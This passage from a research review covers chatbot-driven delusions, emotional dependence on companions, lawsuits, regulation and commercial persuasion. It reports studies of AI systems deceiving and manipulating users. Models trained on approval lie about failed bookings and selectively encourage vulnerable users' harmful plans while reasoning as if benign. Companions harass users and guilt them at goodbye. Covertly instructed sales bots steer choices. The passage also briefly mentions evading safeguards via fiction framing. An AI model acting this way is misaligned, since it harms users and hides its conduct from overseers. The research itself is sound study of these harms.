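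*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same logs to study who was influencing whom. The researchers marked whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the chance of later ones, by an amount that fades from turn to turn. The model allowed the user and the chatbot to influence each other's later messages as well as their own. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse.

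A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but half of that effect faded within less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest once accumulated. On average, its own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again, while the other effects raised the odds by 27% to 48%.

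If that is right, flattery is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that has called a theory a breakthrough will keep treating it as one even if the user doesn't push for it. Developers normally want consistency, and users would find an inconsistent companion unconvincing. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

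The analysis infers influence from the order of messages, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. If a user slept less each night and grew more manic, that could affect both the user's messages and the AI's replies. The program that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, so the labelling may account for some of the apparent influence between neighbouring messages.

### Cause, trigger or coincidence

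Newspapers have called these cases "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis usually also involves hallucinations or disorganised thought and can't be diagnosed from chat logs. The larger disagreement is about what the chatbot contributes to the delusions.

A chatbot may supply the subject matter of a delusion without causing it. People have long built delusions around the technology of their day. In 1919, Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, and radio and television later featured in delusions too, without necessarily making anyone ill. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so many of those who develop a psychosis for unrelated reasons will have been using one. A person who is becoming ill may also use a chatbot more because of the illness.

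Other researchers regard the chatbot as a stress that sets off an episode in someone already vulnerable. The strongest claim is that the feedback loop can produce delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Torres had no history of mental illness, which fits this claim, but a first episode with any other cause would look the same. This is also true of the first episodes in the Vanderbilt hospital records.

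Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, 95 about themselves and 90 about someone close to them. Clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot validated the beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports and job loss in 16.8%. About a third of all reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 5.9% mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder.

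The true share of these people with an earlier diagnosis could be much higher than a third. Among those writing about themselves, 54.7% mentioned one, compared with 8.9% of those writing about others, whose form did not ask. The reports are also unverified, and everyone who sent one already believed that a chatbot had done harm.

In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. The GPT-4o update and the new memory feature both came out in April, but OpenAI withdrew the update that same month, so it can hardly explain the cases that began in the summer. The memory feature or the growing number of users might explain them. The pattern could also result from when the reports were collected, since collection began in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer were recent.

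Part of the dispute comes from combining two questions, whether the chatbot started the delusion and whether it made it worse. There is better evidence that chatbots worsen delusions than that they start them. Mehta and colleagues point out that odd beliefs are fairly common in the general population. Clinically serious delusions differ mainly in how firmly people hold them, how much time they spend on them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that will discuss the idea at any hour, and responds as if it were important, could plausibly increase conviction and preoccupation even if it hadn't introduced the idea. "Amplifier" therefore seems the best single description of the chatbot's role, though some cases are coincidence and there may be some in which the person would never have become ill without the chatbot.

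An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. Researchers could instead follow large groups of patients and compare the number of new cases before and after companies change their models. They would need the dates and details of those changes, which only the companies have.

### Newer models and measured remedies

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models behave better by replaying parts of these real conversations. The 589 excerpts came from 18 participants and were chosen because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them. For each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then judged the reply.

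| Source of the replies | Sycophancy | Delusional content |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |

The fairest comparison for GPT-5.4 is with the second run of GPT-4o. Because the researchers had picked out the worst moments, almost any new set of replies, even from the same model, would look better than the originals. GPT-5.4 produced less than a third as much delusional content as that second run. It also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. But OpenAI's models had only returned to the level of sycophancy of GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o.

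Progress elsewhere was uneven. Grok 4.20, without its reasoning mode, produced delusional content in about 70% of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. More reasoning before answering made no significant difference for GPT-5.4. These failures evidently have little to do with a lack of ability, since larger and more capable models were sometimes worse.

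One drawback of replay is that the tested model has to continue a conversation that a worse chatbot has already steered for many messages, and the real user never reacts to the new replies. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have calmed the user down at the start. On the other hand, the main test used at most 20 messages of conversation, and models did worse with longer histories. With 350 earlier messages added, they failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Short safety tests therefore probably underestimate how often models fail.

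Among the possible remedies, changing how developers train models has the most evidence. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is large, and OpenAI's estimate that its GPT-5 update reduced undesired responses is further evidence, although it is unclear from either finding which change in training was responsible. A plainer style is one candidate, given Ibrahim and colleagues' results with cold models. Fact-checking the chatbot and warning users both helped in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but nobody has shown how much either would help a real person in a spiral, and Torres and Brooks spiraled even though they had, in effect, warned themselves.

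Simply making chatbots disagree may not work either. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and they did not analyze what happens when a chatbot refuses or corrects the user. Users could also leave a chatbot that argues for one that doesn't, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic version. A chatbot might do better to take the person's distress seriously, decline to confirm the theory, and suggest showing it to someone who knows the subject.

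Given the effect of long histories, another simple remedy could be to start a new conversation or limit how much of the old one the model can see, which would interrupt the chatbot's influence on itself. A new conversation would help only briefly, however, if the user then restored the chatbot's old personality. Several of the 19 users had developed rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot back in each new session, and one pasted the same text into conversation after conversation to do so.

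## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Users who paste the same text into every new session to bring back "their" chatbot are attached to it. OpenAI estimates that heightened attachment to ChatGPT is about twice as common in a given week as possible signs of psychosis or mania. Attachment often does no harm, but it becomes emotional dependence when someone relies on a chatbot for emotional support so much that it harms them or displaces their other relationships.

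*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, conducted before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for this.

### How dependence develops

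A woman who has moved to a new city for a job might find it easier to tell a chatbot that she is lonely than to tell a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they would expect from sharing an emotional experience with a human or with an AI. Participants expected more emotional support from the human but also more judgement, and the difference in expected judgement was larger.

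The chatbot names what she is feeling and asks her about it, and people tend to rate that kind of answer highly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes users expressing dependence after they had shared their problems and moods and received support.

A chatbot with memory can ask a user a week later how her first team meeting went. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that memory lets such exchanges build up into a kind of biography, which users experience as a relationship. But the impression of a shared history may matter more than the memory itself. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants had a chatbot that could see their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group, but the chatbot's memory made little difference to how attached they became.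 Even participants whose chatbot remembered nothing found it more personalised when its manner was friendlier.

Chatbots are available at any hour and are never in a bad mood. Xu and colleagues argue that a warm system and a cooler one can do the same harm if both are available without limit.

A user may not notice that she is becoming dependent on a chatbot. On any given evening, opening the app is easier than calling a colleague she barely knows, and one evening makes little difference. After several months she has made few friends, and by then the chatbot may be the best listener she has. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI the next time, even if they had originally asked for a human.

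One person quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot may have displaced that person's friends, or the person may have had no friends to begin with. These two situations are hard to tell apart in most research on dependence.

### Where a companion helps

The same woman might talk to the chatbot at night and join a running club at the weekend. The chatbot then adds to her support without replacing any of it. It may even help if she uses it to practise an invitation she is nervous about.

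There is some evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier studies that link even short-term chatbot use to benefits such as less loneliness. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companions gave isolated people meaningful support and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts in students who had nobody else to talk to. But less loneliness can go together with more dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes "satisfied dependents", researchers' name for a type of user who reported being less lonely but scored higher on problematic use.

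Satisfied users' experiences are a poor guide to how chatbots would affect other people. Shi and colleagues let people choose between a human and an AI listener, then assigned them one at random. Participants rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had chosen the AI. Someone who would rather talk to a friend may therefore get less from a companion app than its regular users report.

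Randomised trials of chatbots with a limited purpose have found modest benefits:

- *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single chatbot session with questionnaires alone and reported a sustained reduction in distress.
- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app for six weeks. By the end, users' positive mood was about a third of a standard deviation above the control group's.

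Using an AI companion every day doesn't necessarily become a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But a trial of this size could easily miss a serious effect on one user in a hundred.

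### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an emotionally engaging one. They chose their own topics, followed personal prompts (such as what they were most grateful for) or followed non-personal ones (such as how historical events had shaped technology). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

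| Factor | Randomised? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | For the same time spent, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. |
| Topic | Yes | For the same time spent, people with personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. |
| Time per day | No | People who spent more time were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. |

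The finding about time spent chatting attracted the most concern but has the weakest evidence of causation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but a breakup in the second week would probably also make a participant lonelier and lead them to chat more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for events during the month.

Even the voice results are not purely experimental, because they compare people who spent the same time with the chatbot, and the kind of chatbot affected how long people used it. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Six minutes a day was therefore typical with the engaging voice, but a text user who spent that long was unusually keen. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the voice with differences between the people.

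The advantages of voice faded with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. Heavy users given non-personal prompts became more dependent than heavy users who chose their own topics, which suggests that people can become dependent on a chatbot without confiding in it. Someone who consults a chatbot about every small decision, for example, might find it hard to manage without it.

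Less human-like design sometimes produced more emotional conversations. People disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech, and the text version gave empathetic replies more often (in 47% of messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one). Fang and colleagues suggest that text may let users imagine whatever voice or personality suits them.

All these effects were small. For example, the voice coefficients for loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Most participants had never used a companion app, and their average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average they chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the season could have caused that, and the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

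Shi and colleagues used the same 28-day study to examine whom people wanted to talk to about personal matters. Daily conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. This preference is closer to the last step towards dependence than a loneliness score is, but it is only a stated preference and doesn't show that anyone stopped ringing their friends.

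### A larger trial and a longer follow-up

The trial by Kirk and colleagues was about twice as large and varied the chatbot's manner more precisely. The researchers adjusted Llama 3.1's internal activity with a steering vector, which works like a dial. The model was cold and formal at −1, while at +1 it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal topics or about British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

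These are the average differences between the friendly versions (above 0) and the cold ones (below 0), on scales from 0 to 100:

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed engaging | +7.4 |
| Chatbot seemed helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

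The friendly versions became less appealing with time. They began 11 points ahead of the cold ones on how engaging they seemed, but by the twentieth conversation they led by 4. As the weeks passed, people also felt less understood, yet sadder at the end of conversations. Kirk and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call a split between "liking" and "wanting", in which people keep seeking something even as they enjoy it less.

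Sadness rose over the month for about 68% of participants, and liking fell for about 41%. Both changes occurred in 23% of participants, which is less than the 28% expected by chance if the two trends were unrelated (0.68 × 0.41). The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the friendly version also discussed emotional topics.

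The friendly versions briefly lifted people's mood after each conversation, but after a month their users' emotional health was the same as that of people with cold versions, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than people who had only a single conversation, but the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore think the emotional conversations may have kept people from doing something else that would have helped them, though they did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation studies.

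Personal topics went with less dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but with 8.6 points more reliance in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. These results seem to conflict, but the trials used different comparisons. Fang and colleagues compared personal prompts with free choice, and people who can choose their own topics may well choose personal ones. Kirk and colleagues compared personal topics with political debates, and few people would miss debating politics with a chatbot.

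Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that attachment was strongest at about +0.5 on the dial and that the most effusive version put people off. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3 and that models had been getting friendlier since 2023. So models that are better at seeming like a friend probably increase attachment, at least up to a point that current products may not have reached. Training on ratings of single conversations would push developers towards that point, because such ratings capture the early appeal but not its later decline.

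*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This pattern is consistent with emotional dependence, but the study was not an experiment, and people whose friendships were already fading might have kept using a companion for that reason. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for the missing 63% depends on assumptions about who drops out. Two surveys are also too few to show whether companion use, social contact or wellbeing changed first.

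### Harmful replies from a companion

A chatbot's bad replies matter more to someone who depends on it, just as an insult hurts more from a friend than from a stranger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of the excerpts and sorted it into six kinds.

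| Kind of behaviour | Share of harmful cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user has refused |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user says her child is being bullied |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Claiming not to feel like an AI any more |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Presenting heavy drinking as harmless |
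| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has been watching the user |

Relational transgression means breaking the unwritten rules of a relationship. It includes disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity. One user felt betrayed because Replika described an affair. When a user asked whether to leave work early, the chatbot said they should because they wanted to spend more time with it.

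Zhang and colleagues also distinguish four roles, depending on who starts the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot takes part.

| Role | Who starts it | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Chatbot | Carries out the harmful behaviour | It insults a user without provocation. |
| Instigator | Chatbot | Encourages or normalises something the user might then do | It brings up smoking and describes it as cool. |
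| Facilitator | User | Helps or joins in | A user wants to drink to excess, and it offers to help. |
| Enabler | User | Approves, or fails to object | A user praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and it agrees. |

Distinguishing these roles is useful because they call for different fixes. A filter on the chatbot's messages could catch most insults without any information about the user. To avoid enabling, the system has to recognise what the user is proposing and sometimes disagree, which sycophancy makes less likely. Facilitating and enabling are hard to tell apart, though, when the help consists only of words.

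People post screenshots that are funny, touching or shocking, so the 29.3% does not estimate how often Replika misbehaved. It may also overstate the share of excerpts that were harmful, because human coders found harm in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts (22.7%), while GPT-4o, which labelled the rest, flagged about 30%. Many cases came from role-play. The study did not measure what happened to users afterwards.

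The Replika conversations are also old, and newer models would probably make fewer clumsy mistakes. Disregard, the largest category of relational transgression, often looks like a failure to follow the conversation. A more capable companion would respond properly to the news about the bullied child, which would give its user more reason to trust it. If it then approved of a bad idea, the user would presumably find the mistake harder to spot than Replika's.

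### When a companion changes or disappears

A company's decisions can also hurt users who are attached to its chatbot. In early 2023, after complaints about unwanted sexual advances, Replika's owner abruptly switched off erotic role-play for everyone, including people who regarded the chatbot as a partner. A month later it restored the feature for some users. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss when the company's policies or technical changes suddenly altered or ended the relationship.

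Smaller changes to a chatbot can also hurt users. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, one participant told her companion, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." A chatbot can produce an explanation, as a human partner could, but the actual reason may be an update that the model has no information about.

These reports come from people who were upset enough to describe their distress, so they don't show how common it is. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some idea for ordinary users after a month. When it ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, and they were much sadder about the conversations ending than the rest. For most versions of the chatbot, between 2% and 3.5% felt worse after the goodbye, but 15.8% did with the coldest version.

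Developers sometimes have good reasons to withdraw a model. OpenAI removed the sycophantic GPT-4o from ChatGPT's consumer app on 13 February 2026, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. Users who had come to depend on its manner all lost it that day. Xu and colleagues use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for harm that a protective measure produces. Advance notice and a chance to say goodbye would probably cost a company little, and the trial suggests that a goodbye rarely makes things worse.

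### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide. In the two most prominent cases, no court has decided whether a chatbot contributed to the death.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the product's design had contributed to his suicide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes two early rulings in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The court accepted that the chatbot was a product for liability purposes because the claims concerned specific design features, and it declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. These rulings concerned whether the claims could proceed and did not establish the cause of death.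 In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and others brought by families, so a trial is unlikely to determine whether the chatbot's design contributed to the death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. Adam had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT later encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. The family filed his chat logs as evidence.

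OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he evaded its safeguards by presenting his requests as fiction, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in many messages and undermine that advice in others. The harder questions are whether the conversations changed what he did, and what OpenAI owed a user in his position.

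*Raine* is still pending. It is one of twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court now handles together (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In these proceedings, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a service. If the court agrees, product liability law might not apply. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three more suits in the same court in October 2026. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old who, according to the lawsuit, had no history of mental illness.

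The lawsuits can establish what a company knew and how it designed its product, but not whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because people who were helped by a chatbot have no reason to sue.

### Rules in California and China

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referrals to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and they must take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

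The law's effect on dependence is not yet known, but there are reasons to expect it to be small. Participants in both large trials knew they were talking to an AI, and some became attached anyway. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes a day, so the law's reminder after three hours would never have appeared. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be useful, but OpenAI's defence in *Raine* cites more than 100 such referrals to one boy who died, so a high count does not show that referrals keep users safe.

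China's measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It required providers to monitor users for signs of harmful use and intervene, and to have a human operator take over in some cases where a user seemed at risk of self-harm. It also required providers to get users' explicit consent before training models on their conversations.

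The first visible effect was that companies withdrew products. Shortly before the measures took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing their humanlike agents. This may prevent new attachments, but it also ends existing ones. Xu and colleagues predict that users who lose a companion this way will often move to less regulated models and role-play communities, where nobody monitors them.

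Xu and colleagues object both to restricting everyone and to relying on lists of vulnerable groups. A widower may be at far greater risk in March than in January, and he appears on no list. They want systems to respond to signs in the conversation itself, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or an increasingly exclusive attachment to it, and to drop the assessment when the situation changes. This approach suits dependence that develops gradually, but it requires the chatbot to interpret intimate conversations continuously, and any classifier will make mistakes. They make a partial exception for children. A companion chatbot may shape a child's expectations of relationships without the child ever writing anything that looks like a warning sign, so age may be the only information the system can use.

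## Influence that serves the company running the system

Emotional dependence can be profitable. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, add-ons and advertising, all of which bring in more when users stay longer. Other operators gain when a customer buys something or leaves a good rating.

A chatbot may serve the company's interests at the user's expense because somebody instructs it to, for instance by putting a sales target or a hidden goal in the system prompt. It may also do so without instruction if the company trained it on engagement or approval, because that training strengthens any behavior that raises them, which can include manipulation. An investigator could find a hidden sales target by reading the system prompt, but couldn't learn from it what the training had rewarded.

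### A chatbot with instructions to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much such instructions change what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real Kindle catalogue to receive after the study. They had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

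| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

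The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large one. The five models did not differ significantly. Labels and a warning lowered the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this drop was not significant, which weakens the case for labelling as the obvious remedy. Without labels, only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any steering, although those who did could usually name the right books.

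The chatbot that hid its purpose had half the effect of the one that didn't, measured against the 20% expected by chance. An operator worried about complaints might well accept the smaller effect to keep the purpose hidden.

It is less clear that these participants lost anything. The sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were no worse than the others. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, participants in every group kept it about equally often. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels all along. The experiment is therefore better evidence of process harm than of outcome harm. A real shop would not choose its sponsored products at random, and the loss to customers would depend on how much worse or more expensive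 those products were.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an earlier, higher-stakes experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden objectives, but no instructions on which tactics to use, steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

The same paper reports a more hopeful result on warnings. In one experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them saw warnings that named the manipulative tactics in each reply, highlighted the wording and explained what aim it might serve. Their beliefs shifted towards the chatbot's goal 78% less than those of people who saw no warnings. A "Sponsored" label gives far less information, which may explain why it helped the book buyers so little, though a shift in belief and a choice of book are different measures. Users would probably have to get a warning tool like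 this from someone other than the operator, since a company with a hidden goal has no reason to install it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI products

ChatGPT now carries ads in 89 countries. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in early 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. By late summer the ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion. They appear only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, while Digital Trends reported at least 900 million.

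According to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, the system picks ads based on the current conversation, what the user seems to want and what the ad contains. If the user has left personalisation on, it may also use signals from other conversations. Someone planning meals for a first marathon might see an ad for grocery delivery. OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them apart from ChatGPT's answers, does not share conversations with advertisers and does not let ads influence what ChatGPT says. When it announced the tests, it also planned to keep health, mental health and politics free of ads, as The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once found it easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy.

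If the company's description is accurate, these ads resemble the neutral listing in the book experiment much more than the persuasive chatbot. The formats now in development could be closer to the chatbot. In September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with a few American advertisers, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company's plan to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. A sponsored agent is a chatbot that works for the seller, and how strongly it steers people will depend on instructions that the user probably won't see.

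Google has put ads into the AI-written answers in its search engine. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that they cluster in clothing and electronics. Google's Gemini app had no ads in December 2025, and the company said then that it had no plans to add any. By spring 2026, Google's chief business officer was open to the idea, according to *Google is now open to exploring inclusion of ads in Gemini app* (Shrivastava, 2026).

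Even if a company keeps ads out of its chatbot's answers, it can still have a commercial reason to shape them, because longer and more frequent conversations create more chances to show ads. This incentive would affect the answers through training rather than through an instruction to sell.

### Training on users' approval

Carroll's example of Pedro, the user with a methamphetamine addiction, comes from a set of experiments on this kind of training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeated a simple loop:

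1. The chatbot talks to a large number of simulated users.
2. Each simulated user gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. A training algorithm makes the approved replies more likely and the others less likely.
4. The new version of the chatbot starts again at step 1.

The experiment began with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3 that behaved well in nearly all the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in every one. In one situation, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. In therapy-style conversations, where users wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence, it learned to encourage them.

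In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. Most real people presumably would not, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, as few as 2%. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest could make their own decisions. After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users' harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice. The researchers showed this with two conversations that differed only in the user's character. The chatbot still learned to tell the groups apart when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

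Some invented numbers show why training leads there. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from susceptible users and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns the reverse. With 2% of users susceptible, the average rewards are:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96
- harmful replies for everyone: 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96
- harmful replies for the susceptible and sound advice for the rest: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

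The last policy scores only 0.04 higher than the first, but an algorithm that maximises reward will still move towards it if the model can tell who is who. Inferring people's traits is a communicative ability, and here it makes the harmful policy easier to learn and harder to notice. A company watching its average satisfaction score would see a small improvement.

Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations. With the bookings, however, it stopped the lies but left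 the chatbot steering people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user. The reasoning rarely contained a plan to exploit people, which is another reason to be careful about inferring a system's intentions from its written reasoning.

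All these users were simulated, and the researchers chose what the users would reward. Williams and colleagues reply that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real people responded this way. That seems plausible, since Claude users tended to approve of conversations that could disempower them, although approval does not always push a model toward such behavior. The experiments show how a company could unintentionally produce a chatbot that exploits some of its customers, but not how many companies have done so.

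### Replies to a goodbye

Commercial companion apps already behave in ways that would benefit their operators. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye instead of just closing the chat in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of some groups of long conversations.

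The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The rate was lowest on Chai (13.5%) and highest on PolyBuzz (59%), with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

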